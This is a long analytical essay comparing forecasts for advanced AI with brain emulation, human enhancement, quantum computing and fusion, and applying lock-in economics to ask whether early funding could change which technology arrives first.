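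The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", inferred from these figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This milestone is somewhat more demanding than advanced AI as defined here, so their forecasts imply roughly even odds of advanced AI by the end of 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

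Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman researcher. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending workers' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027. Much of the evidence comes from one company, so the agreement among these dates is less reassuring than it looks. The group warns that it wrote the update quickly and may have made modeling errors.

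In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. An AI could excel at AI research and still lack the data to master other fields, and METR's evidence has no bearing on how long mastering them would take. This objection seems right, and it matters more for when advanced AI arrives than for when a superhuman AI researcher does.

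Others doubt that benchmarks reflect real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The measure was a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmarks put the best horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for real work, which would be about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the same models, the gap was 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. One possible reply is that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies.

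Many forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than they did before. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many people were reacting to the same METR study, so these changes are not all independent evidence.

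Most recent forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts were closer but still expected too little progress, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it slightly.

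But people can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra called the January forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The new tasks are harder, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the original guess looks fairly good.

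The dispute over 2027 matters a great deal for AI policy but much less for whether AI or emulation comes first. Even if advanced AI arrived ten years later than the AI Futures Project expects, it would still come before most forecast dates for a human emulation.

### What neuroscientists can record, map and simulate

The table shows how far researchers had come in recording, mapping and simulating the brains of five species as of September 2025, when Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field.

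| Species | Neurons | Best recording of single neurons | Wiring map | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About 50% of neurons | About ten complete maps | Basic behaviors in a virtual body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80% of the brain | Several whole-brain scans, with checking under way | Particular circuits, such as those that steady the eyes |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete maps of a male and a female brain | Whole brain, for a few behaviors such as feeding |
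| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million neurons | A cubic millimeter, 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | Tiny areas, in patients | A cubic millimeter, with 104 neurons fully checked | Whole-brain trial with largely invented wiring |

The best recordings are also short and usually too slow to capture every spike. The human brain simulation, run at Fudan University in 2024, used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate about five minutes of activity in 86 billion neurons, at 1/120 of normal speed. Its wiring came from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. It showed that computers can simulate a network of roughly that size, but gave little evidence of how close anyone is to copying a brain.

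Skeptics often point out that nobody has emulated the worm, although biologists published its wiring in 1986. Schons, who led the brain emulation survey, replies in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that the worm is unusually hard to record. As it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second, and its body bends into shapes that no current software can follow. This is a fair answer, but it also weakens the case for optimism about larger animals. Schons says each species often needs its own breakthroughs, so success with a fish may not carry over to a mouse.

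The hardest problem for larger brains is recording their activity. Researchers can scan dead tissue for as long as they like, but they have to record a brain while it is alive and working, and light and electrodes reach only part of it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future. They plan to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its activity, and then infer the activity of mouse and human neurons from scans. Schons calls this approach speculative. Any predicted date for a human brain emulation therefore assumes that a method nobody has yet shown to work will succeed.

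### The falling cost of wiring maps

The first map of a worm's nervous system cost about $16,500 per neuron, adjusted for inflation. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030. It uses budgets of $1 billion for mapping a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human brain. At $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion, within the budget.

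The projected drop is steep, since the cost took nearly four decades to fall 165-fold and would now have to fall another hundredfold in about five years. Mouse and human neurons are also larger and more complicated than fish neurons. Schons estimates that checking the software's tracing costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, before any other expense.

The best reason to expect the cost to fall rapidly is that most of it is human labor. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that checking the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, tracing software that Schons says reduces human checking about 80-fold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, checking would cost about $90 million to $260 million. Other researchers have found ways to enlarge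 brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, and to give each neuron its own color code. Schons now thinks a complete map of a mouse brain could be made in about five years for $100 million.

### A virtual fly that cannot learn

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly's brain. Its video showed a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account of how the virtual fly works.

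The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a map of an adult fly's brain. Each neuron is a very simple unit that adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. When the virtual fly touches sugar, the software activates the matching taste neurons, and activity spreads through the network. Every 15 milliseconds, the software reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "go faster". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs.

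The virtual fly has almost none of the mechanisms for learning. Its connections do not change with experience, and it has no real equivalent of hunger or hormones. Its visual neurons respond to what is in front of it but barely affect what it does. Eon used only a few of the more than a thousand command neurons in a real fly, and the team chose partly by hand how strongly each one affects the body.

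An experiment at the University of Washington showed that lifelike movement can be misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body. They randomly connected signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked much like a real one, although worms have no legs. They argue that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's neurons, because all the learning took place in the artificial network.

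In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga makes a similar point about Eon's fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agrees that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The criticism applies most strongly to the fly's walking, which depends on trained controllers. Its feeding and grooming are better supported, because an earlier version of the brain model, without a body, matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Even then, the researchers had to silence most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering.

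Whether something like Eon's fly counts as an emulation depends on the standard. The minimum requirements in the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* include nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring and a variety of cell types, but not learning. Schons says any viable emulation must include changes in wiring, and that no existing model meets all his criteria. People could therefore disagree by years about when the first fly emulation arrived, as they already do about AI.

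### Dates for a human emulation

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or young fish in three to eight years, or about 2029 to 2034. The Allen Institute gives the same range, but its article describes the same project, so the estimate isn't independent. If that succeeds, Schons thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times as high, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human.

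Neuroscientists as a group expect a much longer wait. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The public forecasting question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (Metaculus, 2019) gives a date in between. The table compares these estimates with the median from Sandberg's 2014 model.

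| Forecast | Date of forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's model, if emulation ever arrives | 2014 | – | – | 2064 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, median | 2024 | 2045 (worm) | 2065 | 2125 |
| Metaculus, 173 forecasters | October 2025 | – | – | November 2073 |
| Schons, optimistic | 2026 | 2029–2034 (fly or fish) | 2030s | Late 2040s |

Schons and the survey differ partly because Schons gives an optimistic date and the survey reports a median. With his margin for delay, Schons's human date could fall between the late 2040s and the late 2090s, which includes the Metaculus estimate. Many neuroscientists also doubt that a scan would be enough. Their median estimate was about a 40% chance that anyone could, even in theory, create a successful emulation from the structure of a preserved brain.

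Neither group is a neutral sample. Schons drew on conversations with people in the field, who are probably more optimistic about its prospects than most scientists. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists contacted for the survey responded, and those who did may have had unusual views.

Schons's late 2040s date is also for a generic human brain, because he expects researchers to combine data from many individuals. A copy of a particular person's brain would come later.

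### Enhanced children and enhanced adults

Genetic enhancement of embryos has a delay that money can't remove, because the children have to grow up. If parents began to use a highly effective method in 2027, their children would start research careers in the early 2050s, at about 25. Tests might show by the late 2030s that the method worked. If that first demonstration counts as arrival, the technology would arrive more than a decade before the children could contribute to science. A few gifted researchers would change little, so the main effect would come later, after many more parents had used the method.

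Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait, but the existing ones do little to raise intelligence. Stimulants can help a tired person stay alert, but that doesn't mean they make a rested person a better scientist. Brain implants let some paralyzed people control a computer. But according to Schons, implanted electrodes usually record at most about 1,000 neurons at a time, and reading signals from a brain does not improve its reasoning. Editing genes in an adult brain would require safely reaching billions of cells, and some of the relevant genes probably have most of their effect while the brain is developing.

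The likely date for making people much smarter depends on the method. Methods that work on embryos have almost no chance of affecting the arrival of AI before the 2050s. One that works on adults could in principle come in any year, but it would need a discovery whose timing nobody can predict. If advanced AI arrives by the 2030s, only a method that works on adults could make people much smarter in time to prepare for it.

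### Quantum computers and fusion

The companies that build quantum computers give the most specific dates for them. In June 2025, IBM announced a plan for a machine with 200 error-corrected qubits in 2029 and one with 2,000 in 2033. The 2029 machine would be too small to break a 2048-bit RSA key, which takes more than a thousand such qubits by current methods. Experts surveyed by the Global Risk Institute in 2024 were less optimistic than the companies' schedules, putting the chance of a quantum computer that could break such keys within ten years at roughly a fifth to a third.

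In December 2022, a fusion experiment at the National Ignition Facility in California released more energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel. But the lasers drew roughly a hundred times as much electricity as the reaction released, so this was a long way from a power plant. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, has been aiming to get more energy out of the fuel than it puts in in 2027, using a different kind of reactor. In December 2024 it announced plans for a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s.

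ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, shows how far such targets can slip. When its members signed their agreement in 2006, they planned to start it up in 2016. Under a 2024 plan, research operations will begin in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039. Private reactors are smaller and may be finished faster, but their target dates also come from their builders.

These technologies could arrive closer in time to advanced AI than emulation does, depending on the milestone. A fusion reactor that briefly yields more energy than its fuel absorbs might well come before advanced AI. But if advanced AI arrives anywhere near the dates forecasters now give, fusion almost certainly won't be supplying a large share of the world's electricity by then.

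### Emulation against AI, head to head

A few forecasts compare emulation with AI directly. In October 2025, Metaculus showed a 1% chance that emulation would be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. A year earlier, 71 forecasters on the same site gave a 3% chance on the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, which concerns a bet about whether emulations will come before an advanced AI designed from scratch.

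The 1% chance of emulation coming first is lower than the average dates alone would imply. In October 2025, the estimated wait for a human emulation was 48 years. If the wait for advanced AI were eight years, a number chosen only for illustration, and both technologies had constant hazard rates, emulation would have a chance of 8 / (8 + 48), or about 14%, of coming first. The 1% figure makes more sense if emulation still requires several steps in sequence.

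Robin Hanson, an economist who has written a good deal about emulation, made another bet with Joshua Fox, at even odds. The bet will be judged when human-level machines first control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computers. Hanson wins if emulations, or systems closely based on them, control more of the machines' share than other kinds of AI do, and Fox wins if they control less. Hanson could therefore lose even if emulation arrived first. The loser pays whatever $3,000 invested in S&P 500 index funds has become by then. The bet is void if its terms no longer make much sense, for example if nobody can tell whether a system derives from an emulation.

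Hanson argues for emulation on the grounds that complicated systems are hard to rebuild from scratch. A city, a language or a legal code contains countless details that people have adjusted to one another over a long time, so it is usually easier to adapt than to replace. The human mind is among the most intricate of these systems, and the world economy has adapted to it in detail. Hanson therefore expects machines that copy the mind's details wholesale to have a large advantage over machines whose designers have to reinvent those details.

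Language models have weakened this argument, though it was a reasonable one. They learn a great deal from text about how people think, write and work, without anyone scanning a brain. This gives developers a cheaper way to get some of the detail that Hanson thought only an emulation could provide. He may have been right that this detail matters, but he would still lose the bet. Under a clause added to its terms, the outcome depends on whether the winning systems are closer to a copy of one brain's connections or to the general algorithms in AI journals, and language models are clearly closer to the algorithms.

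### How far to trust the rivals' dates

Forecasts of emulation are largely untested. AI forecasters can learn from their mistakes within months, as Cotra did. But the Metaculus question on human emulation is due to be settled in 2300, so few of the people who answered it can expect to find out how accurate they were. A small group of forecasters can also be accurate on average but unable to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. That difference would matter to a funder who hoped to make emulation arrive first.

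The Metaculus values are also old, dating from 2024 and 2025, before METR's studies of November 2026 led many people to expect AI sooner. The Metaculus forecasters would probably now give emulation an even lower chance of coming first.

Many forecasts for rival technologies may also leave out help from AI. Schons considered it but doubts that AI will speed up emulation much, because the work involves dozens of sequential steps, many of them physical. But a forecaster who expects advanced AI in 2030 and human emulation in 2073 implies that emulation would take another 43 years even with advanced AI available throughout. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a common view among people who expect superintelligence soon, that it might compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, the 43 years would shrink to about four, and emulation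 would arrive around 2034.

That would change emulation's date by almost four decades without changing the order, because most of the help would come only after advanced AI had arrived. The order could change if AI became good enough to speed up neuroscience but then stopped short of matching people at nearly everything else, because emulation would then get much of the benefit of AI before advanced AI arrived. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial slowdown in its forecasts, and no one has published separate odds on emulation with and without a long pause in AI.

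## When does an early lead become permanent?

An AI boom can take people and chips from a rival technology, but the rival could recover if the boom ended. Lock-in, in which an early lead reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up at reasonable cost, lasts longer. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, the economist Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that if every firm did better as it grew, the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but he could not work out which firm that would be.

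### Two technologies that improve with use

A century later, Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied the problem by treating the order in which people buy as random. In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, both become more useful as more people adopt them. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive one at a time in random order. Each buyer chooses whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive, given their own preference and how many people have already adopted each, and then keeps it for good.

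Suppose buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. A technology with no adopters is worth 10 to a buyer who prefers it and 3 to one who doesn't, and each earlier adoption adds 2 to its value. At first, buyers follow their own preferences, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if decided by a coin toss. Once A is four adopters ahead, even a buyer who prefers B will choose A, because the lead adds 8 to A's relative value and the buyer's preference is worth only 7. From then on everyone chooses A, and each choice makes A more attractive to the next buyer.

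In general, a lead becomes permanent when it exceeds the value of a buyer's natural preference divided by the value that each adoption adds. Here that is 7 / 2 = 3.5, so either technology wins once it is four buyers ahead. One of them is certain to get that far ahead eventually, after 16 buyers on average. If the first four buyers all prefer A, which has a 1 in 16 chance, A's lead is already permanent. Someone who knew every buyer's preferences but not the order of arrival could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one.

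If the threshold is *k* and A starts *x* adopters ahead, A's chance of winning is (*k* + *x*) / 2*k*. The table shows this chance for the example, then for a case where each adoption adds only 0.3, so the threshold is 24. The last column is for the example with B more popular, which requires a longer formula.

| A's head start | Each adoption adds 2 | Each adoption adds 0.3 | Each adoption adds 2, and 60% of buyers prefer B |
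|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | 63% | 52% | 27% |
| 2 | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| 3 | 88% | 56% | 65% |
| 4 | 100% | 58% | 100% |

A head start of two adopters matters a great deal when adoption adds a lot of value, but very little otherwise. With a head start of three adopters, A will probably win even though most buyers prefer B.

Timing therefore matters a lot to a government that wants B to win. Suppose it knows each buyer's preference and pays just enough to make them choose B. If it starts before anyone has bought, it has to win over four buyers in a row, and the payments total 8 on average. If it waits until A is 14 ahead, it has to win over 18 in a row, and the payments total about 220. A small subsidy at that stage would achieve nothing, because even a buyer who prefers B would get 21 more from A.

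*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, advised governments that clearly prefer one technology to intervene in its favor at the outset. But it warned that a government may not know which technology will prove better, and that exploring many unknown ones is expensive.

Lock-in also depends on continued gains from adoption. Arthur noted that if these gains level off, both technologies may survive. If a technology becomes more expensive with use, as hydroelectric power does once engineers have dammed the best rivers, buyers move to the alternative and the two share the market. Arthur's model assumes that buyers cannot wait and that nobody owns either technology. Critics later objected to both assumptions.

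### Research follows the leader

In Arthur's model, a technology improves automatically as people adopt it. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) instead models scientists who choose which technology to improve. The paper is about clean and dirty energy, but much of its reasoning applies to any two technologies when one is ahead.

Scientists in this model work on the technology where an invention would earn the most. The more advanced technology usually has the larger market. It also gives them more to build on, since a 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10% improvement to a poor one. But the output of the less advanced technology is scarcer and sells for a higher price, which encourages scientists to work on that technology instead.

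Which pull is stronger depends on how easily buyers can replace one technology's output with the other's. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *ε*. If the price of one output rises by 1% relative to the other's, buyers reduce their relative use of it by *ε*%. When *ε* is above 1, the two are substitutes, and research flows to the leader. When *ε* is below 1, they are complements, which people need together, and research flows to the one that is behind until it catches up.

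If both technologies are equally easy to improve, the profit from working on the lagging one, as a fraction of the profit from working on the leader, is roughly

(productivity of the laggard / productivity of the leader), raised to the power (1 − *α*)(*ε* − 1).

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to machines, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third. If *ε* is 3, the power is 4/3, and scientists can make only about 40% as much profit from a technology half as productive as the leader. They therefore all work on the leader, and the gap widens.

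A government could reverse this with a subsidy that added about 150% to the profits from improving the lagging technology. All the scientists would then switch to it. If their work improved it by 2% a year, it would catch up in 35 years. Once it was slightly ahead, it would be the more profitable technology to work on even without the subsidy, which the government could then end. A temporary subsidy can therefore redirect research permanently if *ε* is above 1. If *ε* is below 1, the subsidy has no lasting effect, because scientists go back to whichever technology is behind.

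Acemoglu and colleagues also give a stricter condition. A temporary subsidy can stop dirty production from growing, and so prevent an environmental disaster, only if *ε* is at least 1 / (1 − *α*), or 1.5 with their figures. When substitution is weaker, a growing economy keeps using more of the old technology even after all research has moved to the new one. A funder who only wants to change the direction of research can ignore this condition.

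Delaying the policy makes it more expensive. If the government in the example waits ten years, the leader's advantage grows from 2 times to about 2.4 times. The subsidy then has to start at about 230%, and catching up takes 45 years instead of 35, so the crossover comes 20 years later. The economy also grows more slowly during the catch-up, because scientists are improving machines that few people use yet.

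In the clean energy simulations that Acemoglu and colleagues ran, delaying policy by ten years could do as much harm as permanently losing 8.5% of consumption. That figure assumes that clean and dirty energy are very close substitutes and that the discount rate is low. It also includes extra damage to the climate, so it is a poor guide to other technologies. Their comparison of policies may be more widely useful. In one simulation, a carbon tax had to start 40 times as high without a research subsidy as with one.

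### From submarines to power stations

The best-known historical case is the nuclear reactor. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan published a history of how light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons, came to dominate the industry. The US Navy adopted them early for submarines and paid for much of their development. They suited the Navy partly because they are compact, which matters much less in a power station. Light water had a large head start when a civilian market appeared, and it was well established by the time other designs were ready to compete.

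Gas-cooled reactors had the early lead in civilian nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* reports that they seemed likely to dominate at first, and Britain's first commercial plant was gas-cooled. Light water reactors overtook them because they had more experience and money behind them, most of it from the US Navy, which was not trying to generate cheap electricity.

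American manufacturers then added to light water's lead. They sold 14 plants at fixed "turnkey" prices and lost heavily on them, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017). The low prices led many utilities to underestimate what a plant would cost, and they ordered more without fixed prices. Utilities had ordered most of the plants that now exist before the actual costs of building and running the earliest commercial ones were available. Today more than 80% of the world's power reactors use light water.

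Cowan considered light water inferior to some of its rivals. This is the hardest part of the argument to check, because the rivals never received as much development. The case also differs from Arthur's model, in which use makes a technology better. Nuclear electricity became more expensive as the industry grew, so falling costs are unlikely to explain light water's lead. Cowan later modeled another possible reason, that each trial of a technology also reduces uncertainty about how good it is. Utilities had a better idea of what might go wrong with a familiar reactor, and this may have been reason enough to choose one for such a large investment.

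### Car makers and their own past

A single case cannot show how common lock-in is. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked for it in several decades of car-industry patents from 80 countries, covering about 3,400 firms and individual inventors. They classed patents on internal combustion engines as dirty and those on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean.

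To measure how firms respond to the price of fuel, including tax, the study gave each firm its own fuel price, an average weighted towards the countries where it had filed patents in earlier years. Those are probably the countries where it expected to sell cars. Two firms based in the same country could therefore have different fuel prices, which made it easier to separate the effect of fuel prices from everything else happening in that country.

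Firms that faced 10% higher fuel prices filed about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. Firms that had worked mostly on combustion engines tended to keep doing so, and firms tended to do more clean research if other inventors around them were doing it. Economists call this influence of earlier choices on later ones path dependence. In a simulation, Aghion and colleagues found that fuel prices about 40% above their 2005 level would have allowed clean technology to overtake dirty technology in roughly 15 years.

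These results support the central idea of the 2012 model, which is that prices can redirect research and that research then tends to continue in its new direction. The model and the car study share two authors. The evidence for path dependence is weaker than the evidence for the effect of prices, since a firm may keep working on engines simply because it has always been good at them.

Path dependence can also constrain individual firms without locking in a whole industry. Tesla had never made a combustion engine, and BYD began as a battery maker, so neither had a long history in engines to hold it back. By 2024, more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids. Governments had subsidized these cars heavily, and batteries had already improved for years in phones and laptops.

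### Did the better technology win anyway?

A technology may dominate because it is the best one. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that economists often mistake merit for lock-in, and that many real cases of lock-in do no harm. If two technologies are equally good, nothing is lost when one of them wins by chance. People may also choose sensibly with the information they have and regret it later. Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a market failure only if someone could have known better at the time and had a feasible way to get a better result, and they found no convincing example of this.

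One claim they disputed was that Sony's Betamax video recorder lost to the inferior VHS. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, with tapes that lasted one hour. VHS used a larger cassette, which allowed longer recordings at the same picture quality. In 1977, RCA started selling VHS machines in the United States that could record for four hours, enough for a football game. By the middle of 1979, VHS was outselling Betamax there by more than two to one, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had switched to VHS. Published tests found no consistent difference in picture quality.

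This case is evidence against the idea that early leads are permanent, as well as the idea that inferior technologies win. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years and lost it within months. In Arthur's model, that can happen if the leader has not reached the threshold, or if buyers' preference for the newcomer is strong enough to move the threshold further away.

Liebowitz and Margolis also explain why a better technology might overcome a bad start. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, although B becomes the better choice once more than 30 people have adopted it. An owner of B, such as a patent holder, could pay the first adopter a little over 6 to choose it, then recover the money from later adopters. Buyers who expected B to become popular might choose it without being paid. Arthur's result therefore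 requires that nobody who sees B's potential can profit from it.

David made the typewriter keyboard the most famous example of lock-in, claiming that the standard QWERTY layout was far worse than a later alternative. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed his evidence. In a reply, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David argues that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a market to fail. On his view, even a good keyboard could owe its position to history, so showing that the winner was good does not show that its early lead was unimportant.

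Another reply is that the criticism covers only part of the economy. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry that sides with the skeptics, finds no empirical support for lock-in to inferior technologies in private markets, but says less is known about cases outside them. The reactor case falls partly outside private markets, because the Navy paid for the early development and no owner of a rival design could match its budget.

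Liebowitz and Margolis seem right that economists have shown few cases of avoidable, harmful lock-in. But the order in which technologies arrive can depend on an early lead even if the leading technology is the better one. Ownership also helps the better technology only if it is more profitable for its owner. Suppose brain emulation were safer than AI. Its owner could charge customers for the work that emulations did, but not for the lower risk of catastrophe, because most of that benefit would go to people who never bought anything. Similarly, dirty energy keeps its lead in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues partly because polluters do not pay for the damage they cause.

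Liebowitz and Margolis argue that nobody can prove or refute the claim that electric cars would have been better than gasoline cars if companies had spent a century improving them, because nobody knows what the missing research would have found. The same applies to the claim that emulation would be close by now if it had received AI's budget.

### Machine learning's advantages

Machine learning has most of the features that produce lock-in. AI companies earn revenue, which pays for chips and researchers, and their users provide data on where the models fail. Chip sales fund the development of better chips, and programmers write software for them. Students then learn the methods that the software supports. Each of these makes the next improvement in machine learning easier to achieve than a similar improvement in a less popular approach.

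The computer scientist Sara Hooker called one of these channels the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay. A research idea wins the lottery if it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost at first because ordinary processors ran them too slowly, even though researchers had most of the main ideas by the 1980s. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, turned out to be good at the arithmetic neural networks need. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a large network that learned to recognize cats. A year later a group led from Stanford trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

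Gamers paid for the early development of the graphics chips that neural networks came to use, much as submarine programs paid for the early development of light-water reactors. That early help was luck, but companies now deliberately design chips for the neural networks that already work. An idea that needs a different kind of arithmetic runs slowly on those chips, so it looks worse in early tests and fewer people work on it.

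The hardware lottery is probably a bigger obstacle to new kinds of AI than to brain emulation. Brain simulations already run on graphics chips, and emulation mainly lacks brain data, which no chip can supply.

AI's lead should draw more research away from another technology if the two are substitutes. Emulations and advanced AI would do nearly the same work, so the elasticity of substitution between them (*ε*) would be high, and the model of Acemoglu and colleagues predicts that research will go to whichever is ahead. Fusion is closer to a complement because AI needs electricity. As AI grows, electricity becomes more expensive, which raises the reward for developing a new source. AI's success could therefore make emulation less attractive to investors and fusion more attractive, even if both compete with AI for staff.

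The model may exaggerate the problem for emulation, because its main version allows no spillovers from research on dirty machines to clean ones. AI research does help emulation, by producing software that traces neurons. Acemoglu and colleagues say their results hold with some spillovers, but emulation could still get closer even as its share of funding fell.

In Liebowitz and Margolis's account, the owner of a promising but less developed technology steps in at this point. This seems unlikely for emulation, because a patent lasts about 20 years and most forecasts put a human emulation further away than that. Much of what is missing is also basic knowledge about the brain, which nobody can own. The competing firms described earlier, which prefer easy projects to valuable but difficult ones, would have even less reason to wait.

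### Technologies that do not exist yet

The main limit of all these models is that they explain only which of several usable technologies comes to dominate. Every reactor design in Cowan's history could produce power, both video recorders worked, and people were driving electric cars in the 1890s. By contrast, nobody can adopt a human emulation today. The order in which two unfinished technologies arrive also depends on unsolved scientific problems, and adoption or revenue doesn't guarantee that anyone will solve them.

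The limit follows from the formula for research profits. A technology that does not work yet has zero productivity, so improving it earns zero profit, and a subsidy of 150%, or any other percentage, adds nothing. A funder has to pay for the research directly, without knowing how much is needed. No one can measure how far behind an unfinished technology is, as they could for the laggard in the earlier example, which caught up in 35 years.

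Lock-in can still affect the order of arrival by reducing the effort that goes into a rival. Take the rival with five steps left, each with a rate of 0.1 a year, competing with AI at a rate of 0.2. Its chance of arriving first was 0.4%. If AI's lead draws away half the people working on the rival, and this halves the rate of every step, the chance becomes

(0.05 / 0.25)⁵ = 0.0003, or 0.03%.

AI's lead is most damaging to technologies like emulation, which need many people to complete a long series of tasks. The chance of success for such a technology would fall to about a thirteenth of what it was. The chance for a rival that needed only one breakthrough would fall much less, from 9.1% to 4.8%, because a small group can still make one lucky discovery.

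If emulation somehow came first, its lead would probably not be permanent either. In Arthur's model, a lead lasts only if it outweighs the natural advantages of the alternative. An emulation would cost much more to run than an AI model, so an emulation industry would need a very large lead in software, skills and customers to stay ahead. Emulated workers could also help build the AI that replaced them.

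## Could more money now bring another technology ahead of AI?

Brain emulation is such a small field that one wealthy donor could double its budget. Fewer than 500 people work on it directly, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the total at probably no more than 5,000 even when they include overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts funding specifically for emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. AI companies spend $100 billion to $200 billion a year on research and development. If emulation receives $25 million and AI $150 billion, AI gets 6,000 times as much.

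Basic neuroscience receives more money, though estimates vary. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (State of Brain Emulation Report, 2025) gives a worldwide average of about $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. The memo repeats this figure but adds that the AI model Claude gave $2 billion to $4 billion as a more reasonable estimate, depending on what is counted.

Recent funding for emulation and related work is still small by AI standards. Eon Systems, which made the virtual fly, raised $3.5 million in its seed round, according to Untapped Ventures, an investor. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the map of the fly's brain and now wants to use the same technology across biology. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of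 human* (2026) reports on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though by many current forecasts advanced AI would arrive before they finish.

### Extra funding in the five-step model

Take again the rival with five steps left, each with a rate of 0.1 a year, against AI's 0.2. Its chance of beating AI is one in three for each step and 0.4% for all five. If a donor doubles the rate of one step, the chance for that step rises to one half, and the overall chance is

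0.5 × (1/3)⁴ = 0.006, or 0.6%.

If the donor doubles the rate of all five steps, it is

0.5⁵ = 0.031, or 3.1%.

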